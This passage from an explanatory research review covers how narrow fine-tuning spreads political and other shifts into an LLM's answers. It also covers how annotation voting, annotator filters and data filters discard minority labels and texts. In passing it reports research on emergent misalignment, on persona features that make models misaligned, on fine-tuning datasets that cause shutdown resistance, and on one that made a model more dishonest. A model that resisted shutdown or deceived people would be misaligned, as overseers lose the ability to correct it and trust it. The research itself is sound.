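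| Model | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Economics, right | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Economics, balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Economics, left | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Workplace policy | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Music, right | 0.65 | 0.30 |

These scores suggest an ideological shift less clearly than the average shifts do. Training on right-leaning economics data made the model about as extreme on left-wing prompts as on right-wing ones, and training on the balanced data also raised both scores. Weakened safety training would explain these results better than a change in political opinions. But the workplace model and the right-leaning music model changed more selectively, so weakened safety training doesn't explain everything.

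The food-safety models pushed back less firmly than the original when users described delusions or dangerous plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. The grader scored firmness on a separate set of 40 such prompts. The original scored 0.74 and the model trained on pseudoscience scored 0.10. The model trained on accurate facts in a wellness tone scored 0.58, so a change of tone alone made the answers less safe.

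### Reasons for caution

The effects on Gemma 3 were much smaller. By the same formula, the part that depended on the politics of the economics data was 0.063, about a third of GPT-4.1's. After right-leaning training, Gemma's average score was 0.54, still slightly left of the midpoint. Training on balanced data instead moved it further right, to 0.52.

The balanced economics data also moved GPT-4.1 to the right. The original model scored −8.38 on the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, where negative scores are left-wing. It scored −4.00 after training on right-leaning economics and −3.50 after training on balanced economics. Graham and colleagues take this as a sign that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications relative to GPT-4.1's starting point. The model may also have learned to give balanced answers, which would pull any left-leaning model toward the centre.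 In that case, some of the movement caused by the right-leaning data is also a loss of the original lean, but not all of it, because GPT-4.1 ended up well to the right of the midpoint.

The shifts look smaller on OpinionQA, the set of US survey questions. Graham and colleagues subtracted each model's alignment with Republicans from its alignment with Democrats. The original model scored +0.05, the one trained on right-leaning economics +0.01 and the one trained on left-leaning economics +0.07. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the grader's shifts, because the difference can't exceed the distance between the two parties' own answers. The difference was close to zero for every model on subjects such as trust in science, but on 2020 questions about guns it was +0.21 after left-leaning economics training and −0.03 after right-leaning training.

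On OpinionQA, the right-trained model's alignment with Republicans rose from 0.66 to 0.70, while its alignment with Democrats stayed at 0.71. The rise may partly reflect more varied answers, which can move a model closer to both parties at once.

The choice of grader affected the size of the shifts but not their general direction. Three other models re-scored the answers, and their scores correlated almost perfectly with the original ones across models and categories. With GPT-4o as the grader, the shift was larger after left-leaning economics training (+0.24) than after right-leaning training (−0.14), but with Claude Sonnet 5 it was larger after right-leaning training (−0.21, compared with +0.15).

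The tone of the training answers also mattered. When a Claude model rewrote the economics answers in an ordinary chatbot style but kept their arguments, the shifts fell from about 0.20 in each direction to +0.16 and −0.13. In the food-safety experiment, training on pseudoscience moved even the answers about jigsaw puzzles by +0.59 on a scale from scientific (0) to credulous (1). The grader scored style on that scale, so much of the apparent spread to other subjects is probably a change in how the model writes.

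Graham and colleagues chose the test categories by hand, so their average applies to those categories rather than to political opinion in general. Their confidence intervals account for variation between test questions but not between repeated training runs.

### The inferred-author explanation

Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers an identity from the training answers and then answers other questions from the same point of view. A base model learns from text by many different people, and clues about the writer help it predict what comes next. For example, a writer who argues that regulation usually backfires is more likely than average to favour tough sentencing. If the model has learned this association, training can make all 200 economics answers more probable by strengthening the internal patterns linked to that kind of writer. The answers about sentencing then change too,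 even if the model doesn't reason about an author.

The best evidence for such patterns comes from research on emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature, found using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. This feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and artificially activating it pushed the original model toward misaligned behaviour.

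In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Activating a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting features in misaligned models returned their behaviour nearly to normal. The web pages most closely related to these features included stories about villains and domination. These experiments show that character-like features can cause broad changes in behaviour, but they did not test features for characters such as economists or country music fans.

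In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four models on each of Chen and colleagues' six political topics. They then looked for neurons whose activity differed between the two versions. About 4% of neurons differed on all six topics. When they copied the activity of these neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model, its answers moved right across topics. Copying the activity of neurons linked to one topic mainly affected answers on that topic.

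This is good evidence that the models have something like a shared left–right scale. Such a scale could explain why training on opinions about race changes opinions about science, even if the model has no richer idea of an author. By itself, it would explain why a taste in music has political effects only if the model also places music on that scale.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* directly tests the inferred-author explanation, and the prediction failed. Terry fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B to name either Southern or coastal teams as its favourites, using about 100 examples for each version. Terry expected the Southern version to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. Instead, the two versions gave similar answers to most of the nine political questions, with no clear lean. For example, both became more favourable to the Second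 Amendment, but both supported abortion.

The answers also became more varied. The original model put over 95% of its probability on a single rating for eight of the nine questions, while the fine-tuned versions spread theirs more widely and sometimes justified their ratings incoherently. The results may differ from those for Graham and colleagues' music data because the music answers included opinions and reasons, while a team name alone gives little information about a fan's values. The models were different too, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

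### Rival explanations

Some spillover may come from simple associations between words. Graham and colleagues asked their models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The original GPT-4.1 chose options such as right, clockwise and starboard 47% of the time. This rose to 54% after right-leaning economics training and fell to 42% after left-leaning training. Conservative economists presumably don't turn right more often than other people, so the model inferring what kind of person wrote the training text is a poor explanation for this result.

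Another explanation is that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. To become right-leaning on economics alone, a model has to change its answers on that subject and keep all its others the same. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes supporting research on emergent misalignment, in which the broad solution had a lower loss and was more stable than one confined to the training task. This explanation can hold whether or not the model also infers what kind of author wrote the training data.

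Another possible explanation is that features overlap inside the model. Models represent more features than they have neurons, so strengthening one feature can also strengthen others that share the same neurons. Ye and colleagues note that each of these theories suggests a way to predict which datasets will have side effects, but that researchers have had too few examples to test them. Graham and colleagues don't commit to a cause, but suggest looking for a single internal pattern that accounts for the shifts on all subjects.

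### Mixing in generic data

A common proposal is to dilute narrow data with ordinary questions and answers. Graham and colleagues added 200 everyday and coding questions to each economics dataset, a ratio of 1:1. The shift from the left-leaning data fell by roughly half, from +0.20 to +0.10, and remained significant in all ten categories. The shift from the right-leaning data fell further, from −0.20 to −0.02, and remained significant only for the environment and science.

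The researchers attribute this to GPT-4.1's original left lean, which the right-leaning data had to counteract. The generic answers may have added to that disadvantage. The original GPT-4.1 had written them, so they also trained the model to keep answering as it had before.

Chen and colleagues diluted the political data much more heavily, mixing 1,000 political answers about gender with 52,000 generic examples, a ratio of about 1:50. Llama 2 still shifted substantially on other topics. Because the researchers kept all 1,000 political examples, a small dataset with 2% political content might not have the same effect. Generic data may not be neutral, since training on the generic examples alone also moved the model left.

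Including training examples of the opinions that should stay the same might work better. Nie and colleagues did this for the 19 values they wanted to preserve, and the model's ratings of those values barely changed. But unchanged ratings made up most of their dataset, and a developer can do this only for subjects they think of in advance.

### Changing how the model trains

Zhang and colleagues froze the shared political neurons during fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B, their measure of unintended change on other topics fell from an average of 0.63 to 0.42. They report an average reduction of about 20%, which matches the absolute drop of 0.21, but the relative reduction is about a third. The reduction ranged from 8% when the training topic was science to about half when it was crime. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't help.

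The usual training settings seem less useful. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users on one subject, then measured the same behaviour on others. They found that the two rates followed a simple relationship:

z(rate on other subject) ≈ a + b × z(rate on trained subject)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The values of a and b depended on the pair of subjects but were similar across most models. Changing the learning rate, the number of epochs or the size of the dataset mostly moved a model along the same line. If political opinions follow the same pattern, a developer who reduces spillover by training less will also get less of the intended change.

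When models learned unsafe medical advice, the slope b for do-it-yourself advice was 0.37 if the researchers updated only the last three layers and 0.63 if they updated only the first three. Flattery spread almost completely to other subjects either way. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test political opinions, so it is unclear whether those would spread more like unsafe advice or like flattery.

The prompt used in training may also affect how widely a learned behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models learned a behaviour under a prompt that assigned them a character. The behaviour spread more widely when the researchers had first made that character answer more like the model's default assistant. Graham and colleagues used no such prompt, so their models learned the new answers as the default assistant, which may have helped the opinions spread.

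### Predicting spillover from the data

Reading a dataset is not a reliable way to spot its side effects. Ye and colleagues used automated searches to find 6,575 small datasets with side effects on eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if in the 19th century. They showed 21 machine learning researchers a sample of the datasets and asked which behaviour each dataset would cause. The researchers named a behaviour that the dataset did cause in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, but much of its advantage came from often choosing resistance to shutdown, which two-thirds of the datasets caused.

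Because Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with side effects, their collection doesn't show how common such effects are in ordinary data. But they do happen in practice. Anthropic found that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Of the datasets in the collection, 72% had the same effect on all five other models tested, but some didn't produce it again when the researchers repeated the training. A developer therefore has to test each trained model on subjects outside its data, even if an earlier run on the same data caused no problems.

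## How dissenting labels are outvoted or discarded

In most of the experiments above, researchers chose the opinions in the training data. In ordinary fine-tuning, many of those opinions come from annotators. Developers usually collect several labels for each item and reduce them to one. A dissenting label can disappear when the developer recruits annotators, removes those who seem unreliable, takes a vote, or drops the items on which people disagree most.

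### Recruitment

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the chipmaker NVIDIA's dataset of the same name, which contains rated chatbot answers, in unusual detail. The researchers hired about 1,000 annotators through the labelling company Scale AI. All were based in the United States and fluent in English, so the researchers discarded prompts in other languages. This makes the ratings more competent, but a view that is common abroad and rare in the United States will be rare among these annotators before anyone votes. Other developers disclose much less. Wang and colleagues point out that Meta gave the number of samples behind its Llama 3 models (10 million) but few other details.

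The make-up of the annotator pool affects who gets outvoted. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) examined the Social Bias Inference Corpus, about 45,000 texts labelled for offensiveness, and found that 80% of its annotators identified as white. Among Black annotators, 17.4% had opposed a final label at least once, compared with 12% of white annotators. The gap is only suggestive, because an annotator who labels more texts has more chances to be outvoted.

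A few annotators can also dominate even when the pool is large. HateXplain, another dataset in the same study, had 253 annotators and three labels per text, but one person labelled 5,730 texts, or 28% of the dataset, and had a third of the vote on each.

### Removing unreliable annotators

Some annotators click through a task without reading it because they earn more by finishing sooner. Developers look for them by asking questions with known answers, called attention checks, and by measuring how long people take. *DICES Dataset* (2023), a collection of chatbot conversations rated for safety, flagged 19 of 123 raters using time measures and a qualitative review. Failing an obvious question or answering faster than anyone can read is good evidence of carelessness and has little to do with a person's opinions.

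Many developers also look at the labels themselves and remove annotators who often disagree with the rest. Suppose annotators rate 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. Everyone who reads them agrees that 75 are safe and 5 are unsafe. On the other 20, 70% of annotators say "safe" and 30% say "unsafe". The table shows how often four kinds of annotator would agree, on average, with an honest colleague.

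| Annotator | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Honest, majority view | 94% |
| Always clicks "safe" | 89% |
| Honest, minority view | 86% |
| Clicks at random | 50% |

A filter that drops annotators who often disagree with the others removes random clickers first, then people who honestly hold minority views. Annotators who click "safe" every time stay in longer than these honest dissenters, even though five attention checks based on clearly unsafe answers would identify them immediately.

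In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether real filters make this mistake. They needed datasets that still included labels from known spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered did. In DICES-350, the same 123 people rated 350 conversations on a three-point scale. The other dataset was a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. It had 207 people, 40 of them flagged as spammers, who answered 16 questions about their experience of this work on a seven-point scale.

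Fleisig and colleagues compared three filters, each of which ranks annotators by a score and removes the lowest-ranked first. MACE is a statistical model in which every item has one correct answer, and an annotator either gives that answer or falls back on a personal habit, such as always clicking "no". Fitting the model to all the labels gives an estimate of each annotator's competence. CrowdTruth scores annotators by their agreement with each other and with the combined label, and it penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items. The simplest filter measures each annotator's agreement with every other annotator using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, and averages the results.

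None of the filters was good at finding spammers. In the survey, 167 of the 207 annotators were honest, so removing nobody classifies 81% of them correctly, and no filter ever did better. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa beat removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. They were most accurate when they removed 2 to 4%, which is about two to five people and leaves most of the 19 spammers in the data.

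Fleisig and colleagues measured the error that filtering introduced as the gap, for each item, between the average label of the remaining annotators and that of the honest ones. In the survey, this error hardly changed until the filters had removed about 5% of annotators, and then it rose. On DICES-350, it rose much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other two filters. All three filters also tended to lower the entropy of the labels, meaning the labels became less varied, and CrowdTruth lowered it most.

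The filters failed because real spammers don't behave as the filters' designers expected. Most gave answers much like those of honest annotators. The few who stood out were less random than honest annotators, giving nearly the same answer every time.

To confirm this, Fleisig and colleagues replaced the real spammers with artificial ones. All three filters worked well on spammers who clicked at random. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets. MACE caught them perfectly on DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where the same answer was the most common one for most questions, so spammers who always chose it looked competent.

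Two datasets are weak evidence for a general rule such as "remove at most 5%". The people who collected the data also judged who was a spammer partly from the labels, so some of the flagged annotators may have been honest. But such errors would make the filters look better than they are, because removing an honest annotator with unusual labels would count as catching a spammer. Fleisig and colleagues recommend combining the labels with other evidence, such as timing and test questions.

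### The arithmetic of a vote

After the checks, developers usually take a majority vote. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes the standard procedure, in which the most common label becomes the item's only label, and items without a majority are sent to another annotator or removed from the dataset. It also cites a warning that voting may "drown out valid minority voices".

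The loss is easy to calculate for a question with two possible labels. If a share p of annotators hold a view and the developer picks three annotators at random, the view wins when at least two of them hold it:

chance of winning = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three annotators are drawn at random to label an item, a view held by 30% of annotators wins the majority vote about 22% of the time (0.189 for exactly two of the three holding it, plus 0.027 for all three). The table shows the share of items on which a minority view wins for panels of different sizes.

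| Share of annotators who hold the view | 1 voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 15 voters | 25 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 43% | 41% | 35% | 31% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 1% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

A minority view wins a vote only when its holders happen to form a majority of the panel. This is less likely on larger panels, so adding annotators per item makes the final labels a more reliable record of the majority's opinion but less representative of the whole pool. For a view held by 30% of annotators, entropy falls from 0.88 bits among the annotators to 0.75 bits in a dataset built with three voters per item and 0.13 bits with 25. Voting therefore narrows the range of opinions in the dataset, and it also shifts their average toward the majority.

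Some developers go further and keep only items on which annotators agree. If they collect three labels per item and require all three to match, they keep 37% of the items on which annotators overall are split 70/30, and the label kept is the minority one on 7% of those. They keep every item that all annotators label the same way, so contested questions become rarer in the dataset, and those that remain look more settled than they are.

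### Sexism labels

Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, measured what majority voting removes from two datasets of social media posts that had kept each annotator's label. In one, EDOS, three annotators labeled each post as one of 11 kinds of sexism or as not sexist. The researchers compared the majority label with an expert's label and with the label that the fewest annotators had chosen ("minority aggregation").

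Five of the 11 classes were harder to spot: threats, dehumanisation, backhanded compliments, condescending advice and support for the mistreatment of individual women. Together they made up 26.1% of labels under minority aggregation, 10.9% under majority vote and 12.0% under the expert's decisions. Backhanded compliments, for example, fell from 3.4% under minority aggregation to 0.7% under majority vote.

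Minority aggregation is a deliberately extreme rule because it lets one annotator overrule two. If every disputed post had split two to one, the five classes would make up about 16% of all the individual labels. By that estimate, the vote removed about a third of the labels in those classes. Some of the removed labels were compatible with the winning ones. A post can contain a slur and dehumanise someone, but annotators had to choose one label, and most chose the more obvious one.

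Pandya and colleagues then fine-tuned two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify posts. In the other dataset, which had five annotators per post and only two labels, minority aggregation marked 2.9 percentage points more posts as sexist than majority vote did. The gap between classifiers trained on the two sets of labels was much larger, about 10 points for BERT and 20 for RoBERTa.

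Some of this apparent amplification may be plain error, because the classifiers learned the minority labels much less well than the majority labels. On a standard measure of accuracy that weights both classes equally, BERT, for example, scored 69 out of 100 on the minority labels and 83 on the majority labels.

Amplification was less obvious in EDOS, where some classes had very few examples. Even so, both classifiers trained on majority labels predicted condescending advice, one of the rarest classes, for only 0.15% of posts, though it made up 3.3% of the majority labels in the test data.

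### Ratings of chatbot answers

Developers filter ratings of chatbot answers in similar ways. For HelpSteer2, at least three annotators rated each answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale. If their scores differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated the answer. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three scores that agreed most.

Suppose five people rate an answer 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1, for an average of 3.2. This step keeps only the three scores that agree most, 5, 5 and 4, which raises the average to 4.7 and removes any sign of the disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a later dataset in the series, also averages the three scores that agree most.

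Scale AI also removed annotators whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, Wang and colleagues dropped about 10% of samples because the remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. In total, they and Scale AI excluded about half of all annotations.

Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more, rose from 0.47 in the initial collection to 0.71 after these improvements and 0.79 after the last step. Clearer instructions account for some of the rise. But removing dissenting labels automatically raises agreement, even if they are all sincere, so a higher kappa doesn't show that the deleted labels were mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement comes from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", which is why they didn't set the limit lower than two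 points.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, analyzed HelpSteer2's individual ratings, including those for samples left out of the original release. They also studied MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators per pair. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. They found disputes in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Some annotators strongly preferred opposite answers on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

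The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by cause. A dispute could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| How to interpret an unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
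| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse or comply | 5% | 4% |
| Claims that the model was unable to do the task | 4% | 4% |

Most of these disputes have nothing to do with politics. People who want shorter answers are a minority in some pools of annotators, but that preference isn't a political view. The disputes about refusals come closest to being political. One concerned a request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. Annotators who vote on such answers help decide which subjects the model will discuss.

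The 39% and 24% therefore measure how common disagreement is in this kind of data, not how much political dissent developers discard. The same votes and filters apply to any political disputes a dataset contains.

### Whether a lone dissenter is careless or right

Developers have good reason to filter labels, because they want a model to give correct answers and some annotators miss errors or misunderstand instructions. Wang and colleagues began using several annotators per answer because their early tests suggested that noisy ratings could make it harder for a model to learn which answers deserve a high score.

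Majority voting is a cheap and effective way to correct careless labeling mistakes. If each of three annotators makes a random mistake on 10% of items with two possible labels, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But a view held by 10% of annotators also wins only 2.8% of votes among three randomly chosen annotators, so a developer can't use voting to remove careless mistakes without removing equally uncommon opinions at the same rate.

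Discarding dissenting labels matters less when more of them are errors. Pandya and colleagues had an expert read 100 disputed posts from each of their datasets and decide whether a reasonable person could defend the minority label. The expert judged 76% of the disputes in EDOS and 69% in the other dataset to be valid, and the rest to be noise. GPT-3.5's verdicts matched the expert's in 87% of cases. The validity rates are probably too high, because a reader who looks for a justification will often find one.

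An expert reviewing two posts accepted the dissenting label on one and rejected it on the other. The first post read "Thank God my wife is not like that, this lady is crazy". Two annotators labeled it not sexist, and one labeled it a backhanded compliment. The expert accepted the lone label because the writer praises one woman by insulting another. The second post argued that men should go to war and women should not. Two annotators labeled it a claim about fixed differences between the sexes, and one labeled it a backhanded compliment. The expert treated the lone label as a mistake because the post contains no compliment.

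The expert could tell the cases apart by reading the posts. A developer who sees only a 2–1 split can't. Suppose 10% of annotators sincerely hold a dissenting view and 5% of labels are slips to the opposite answer. A randomly chosen dissenting label is then sincere with a probability of

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

If only 1% hold the view, the probability drops to 0.16. The developer would need to know how common the view is to decide how far to trust a dissenter, but the labels were meant partly to measure that.

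An annotator's record on other items helps distinguish real disagreement from carelessness. Someone who dissents on 15 of 20 posts about immigration but on only 1 of 20 about cooking probably isn't clicking at random. Carelessness is even less likely if several people dissent on the same posts.

Discarding dissenting labels may also bring little benefit when the labels express preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every individual label, then tested how well the models predicted individual annotators' choices. Accuracy differed by at most 1.5 percentage points and was not always higher with majority labels.

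### Separating groups from noise

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) introduced a statistical method based on checking whether people dissent together. The method works like MACE, but each item can have a different correct answer for each group of annotators. The developer first assigns annotators to groups, for example by age or gender. In the model, annotators who are paying attention give their own group's answer, and those who aren't answer out of personal habit. An annotator who disagrees with the majority but agrees with others in their own group therefore counts as competent.

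Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. As they increased the share of items on which the groups disagreed, majority vote and MACE became worse at recovering the minority group's answers, while NUTMEG remained accurate for both groups. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The simulated groups fit NUTMEG's assumptions exactly, so these results show how well it can perform in favourable conditions.

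Recovering a small group's answers takes many more labels per item. When a group made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its answers with 92% accuracy. For a group that made up 10%, the same accuracy would have taken more than 15, mainly because there is a 59% chance that five randomly chosen annotators include no one from the group. Recruiting more people from small groups would cost less than adding random annotators to every item.

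Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers to predict how different groups would rate the politeness and offensiveness of texts. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels worked best. Even majority vote often worked better than training on every raw label, which supports removing some noise. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than any other. The researchers suggest that demographic groups didn't differ systematically in how they judged offensiveness.

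NUTMEG's main weakness is that it protects only disagreement between the groups the developer has chosen, so a careful annotator who disagrees with everyone in their own group still looks like a spammer.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, found that many datasets have too few annotators per text for researchers to trace disagreement to groups of annotators. They looked for texts on which annotators split into opposing camps and tried to explain the split by dividing the annotators into groups. In two datasets with about five annotators per text, some splits remained unexplained under every possible grouping, even though one of the datasets had more than 17,000 annotators in total.

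Estimates improved little beyond about 20 annotators per text, although this figure is based mainly on the DICES data. Ethnicity was related to the splits in three of the four datasets and gender in two, but most of these effects were small.

*Voices in a Crowd* (Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas, 2024) groups annotators who label texts in similar ways, without choosing the groups in advance. It trains a model to predict each annotator's labels, then clusters the model's internal representations. On a dataset about bias in news articles, the best version of the method produced 19 clusters. Seven had a clearly different political make-up from the dataset as a whole, and four differed in education. The other clusters may reflect views that the demographic questions missed, or just noise.

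### Keeping more than one label

A developer can also skip the vote and keep the whole distribution as a soft label. If 70% of annotators call a text offensive, its label is 0.7. The training loss is then

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives to "offensive". This loss is lowest at p = 0.7. With a majority label, the loss is −ln p, which keeps falling until p reaches 1.

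Jigsaw, a large dataset of online comments, uses soft labels of this kind, so a comment that four of five annotators find toxic scores 0.8. People who use the dataset can still discard this information. Arhin and colleagues, for instance, counted every comment that scored 0.5 or above as offensive, which turns the soft labels back into something close to a majority vote.

Soft labels preserve mistakes as well as opinions. A score of 0.7 could mean that 30% of annotators sincerely disagree, or that 20% disagree and 10% made a mistake. Vitsakis and colleagues add that a soft label merges all the dissenters on an item. If two minorities reject the majority label for opposite reasons, the soft label combines them into one group of 30%, and the developer can't see that they disagree on other items.

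Annotator-level labels avoid that problem by recording who gave each answer. Researchers can then train a model with a separate output for each annotator or group, apply NUTMEG, or recount the votes under another rule. Keeping these labels adds little expense because the developer has already paid for them, but publishing them with annotators' personal details creates privacy risks.

Most of this work concerns classifiers and transfers only partly to assistants. A classifier can predict that 30% of people would find a text offensive, but an assistant has to write one answer at a time. Reward models trained on every annotator's label still score the two answers in a pair about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

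### What researchers disclose

Outsiders can rarely find out how much dissent a dataset has lost. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at major language technology conferences. For 76% of the tasks, it found no stated method for resolving disagreements. This category includes tasks in which researchers averaged the ratings instead of keeping every label, and some tasks that had only one annotator per item. When a paper did name a method, it was majority vote just over half the time. Only 14 of the 2,667 tasks used soft labels.

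For 90% of tasks, papers reported how annotators were recruited, but they reported annotators' gender for only 6% of tasks, age for 5% and political orientation for 0.6% (15 tasks).

Annotator recruitment has also changed. Crowd workers labelled the data for 47% of tasks before 2022 and 25% afterward, while the share using other annotators, such as students and hired experts, rose from 32% to 53%. This has probably changed the mix of political views among annotators, but almost nobody has published the data needed to check.

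Overall, the extraction was about as accurate as human readers. However, none of the papers Kunilovskaya and colleagues used to validate it reported political orientation, so the count of 15 is less certain than the other figures. They also selected papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, so reporting in other papers may be worse. The audit covers academic papers, not the private datasets behind commercial assistants.

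## How filters remove texts by and about minorities

Developers also remove whole texts from their training data, mostly with software that filters out pornography, abuse, spam and bad writing. These filters remove some texts by or about minorities too. Most audits of the filters cover the web collections used to train base models, so they are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. For fine-tuning, researchers have tested reward models that developers can use to select examples, and have measured the political balance of one model's finished datasets.

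### How filters choose texts

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which discards any page containing a listed word. The blocklist for C4, a widely used web collection, consists of sexual vocabulary. It ignores context, so it can remove a sex education page for the same word as a pornographic one. Some developers also apply blocklists to web addresses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes address filters that removed 0.9% of 252.6 billion pages and length rules that removed 40%.

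Developers can also filter with toxicity classifiers, like the one Solaiman and Dennison used to test their models. The classifier for Dolma, another web collection, was trained on the Jigsaw comments, so it depends on the judgments of Jigsaw's annotators. HateBERT, another classifier, was trained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse.

Quality classifiers learn to tell approved sources, such as Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages. They then score each page by how closely it resembles the approved sources. Nobody reviews the pages one by one, so a good page can score badly if the approved sources rarely cover its subject or use its dialect. Some newer filters instead use a language model to rate a page's quality or educational value.

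Developers can have a language model or a reward model score each fine-tuning example, then keep the highest-scoring ones. Agiza and colleagues openly selected for political views this way. For their right-leaning dataset, a model scored each post 0 for no political content, 1 for left-leaning content, 2 for content that could express right-leaning views and 3 for strongly right-leaning content.

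When a filter uses biased scores, the effect depends heavily on where the developer sets the cut-off. Suppose the scores of two groups of texts follow bell curves with the same spread, but the second group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that removes the lowest-scoring 1% of the first group removes 1.9% of the second, which hardly changes the mix. A cut-off that keeps only the highest-scoring 10% of the first group keeps 6.3% of the second, so the second group shrinks by more than a third relative to the first.

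### Mentions of minority groups

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used in many training datasets. The filters were the C4 blocklist, a blocklist of slurs, the Dolma classifier and HateBERT. To find mentions of groups, they matched words and people's names to entries in Wikidata, a public database. The table gives the percentage of sentences each filter flagged.

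| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist (sexual words) | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Slur blocklist | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Only the C4 blocklist flagged transgender mentions much more often than cisgender ones. A list of sexual words will catch both pornography that features transgender people and articles about their lives, and these figures don't separate the two.

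Stranisci and colleagues describe calculating the percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the percentages also don't give the chance that a filter will remove a mention. Suppose the filters flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about cisgender people but only 50 of 1,000 about transgender people. With the rates in the table, the blocklist would have flagged about 49 of the cisgender sentences and 38 of the transgender ones. It would remove fewer transgender mentions even though its percentage for them is higher. The description also can't be quite right, because the four rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%. If each sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, they would add up to at least 100%.

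The C4 blocklist flagged 99.3% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1% and the slur list 0.2%. The blocklist consists of sexual words, so a rate this high probably means that many of the sentences come from the same few advertisements or repeat the same phrase. The sample wasn't tiny, since the slur list's rate of 0.2% implies at least 400 sentences, but the paper doesn't report the exact number or a check for duplicates.

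The study also tested three guardrails, which are models that screen prompts and answers once an assistant is in use. All three flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones.

Two linguistics undergraduates then judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. These figures probably overstate how often the systems are wrong on ordinary text, because the researchers picked many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. The students also disagreed on 15% of their decisions, and two people can't represent the range of opinion about what is harmful.

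The students wanted to keep 54 sentences because each expressed a political viewpoint, and to remove 17 for slanted framing. One sentence they wanted to keep accused Democrats of using asylum as a pretext to bring in foreigners and win votes. None of the four pretraining filters flagged it, but all three guardrails classified it as unsafe, so a developer who screened fine-tuning data with these guardrails would have discarded it.

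### African American Language

African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak, has its own grammar. A speaker may leave out "is", for example, and say "he at home". According to *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that the C4 blocklist disproportionately removed texts written in this variety.

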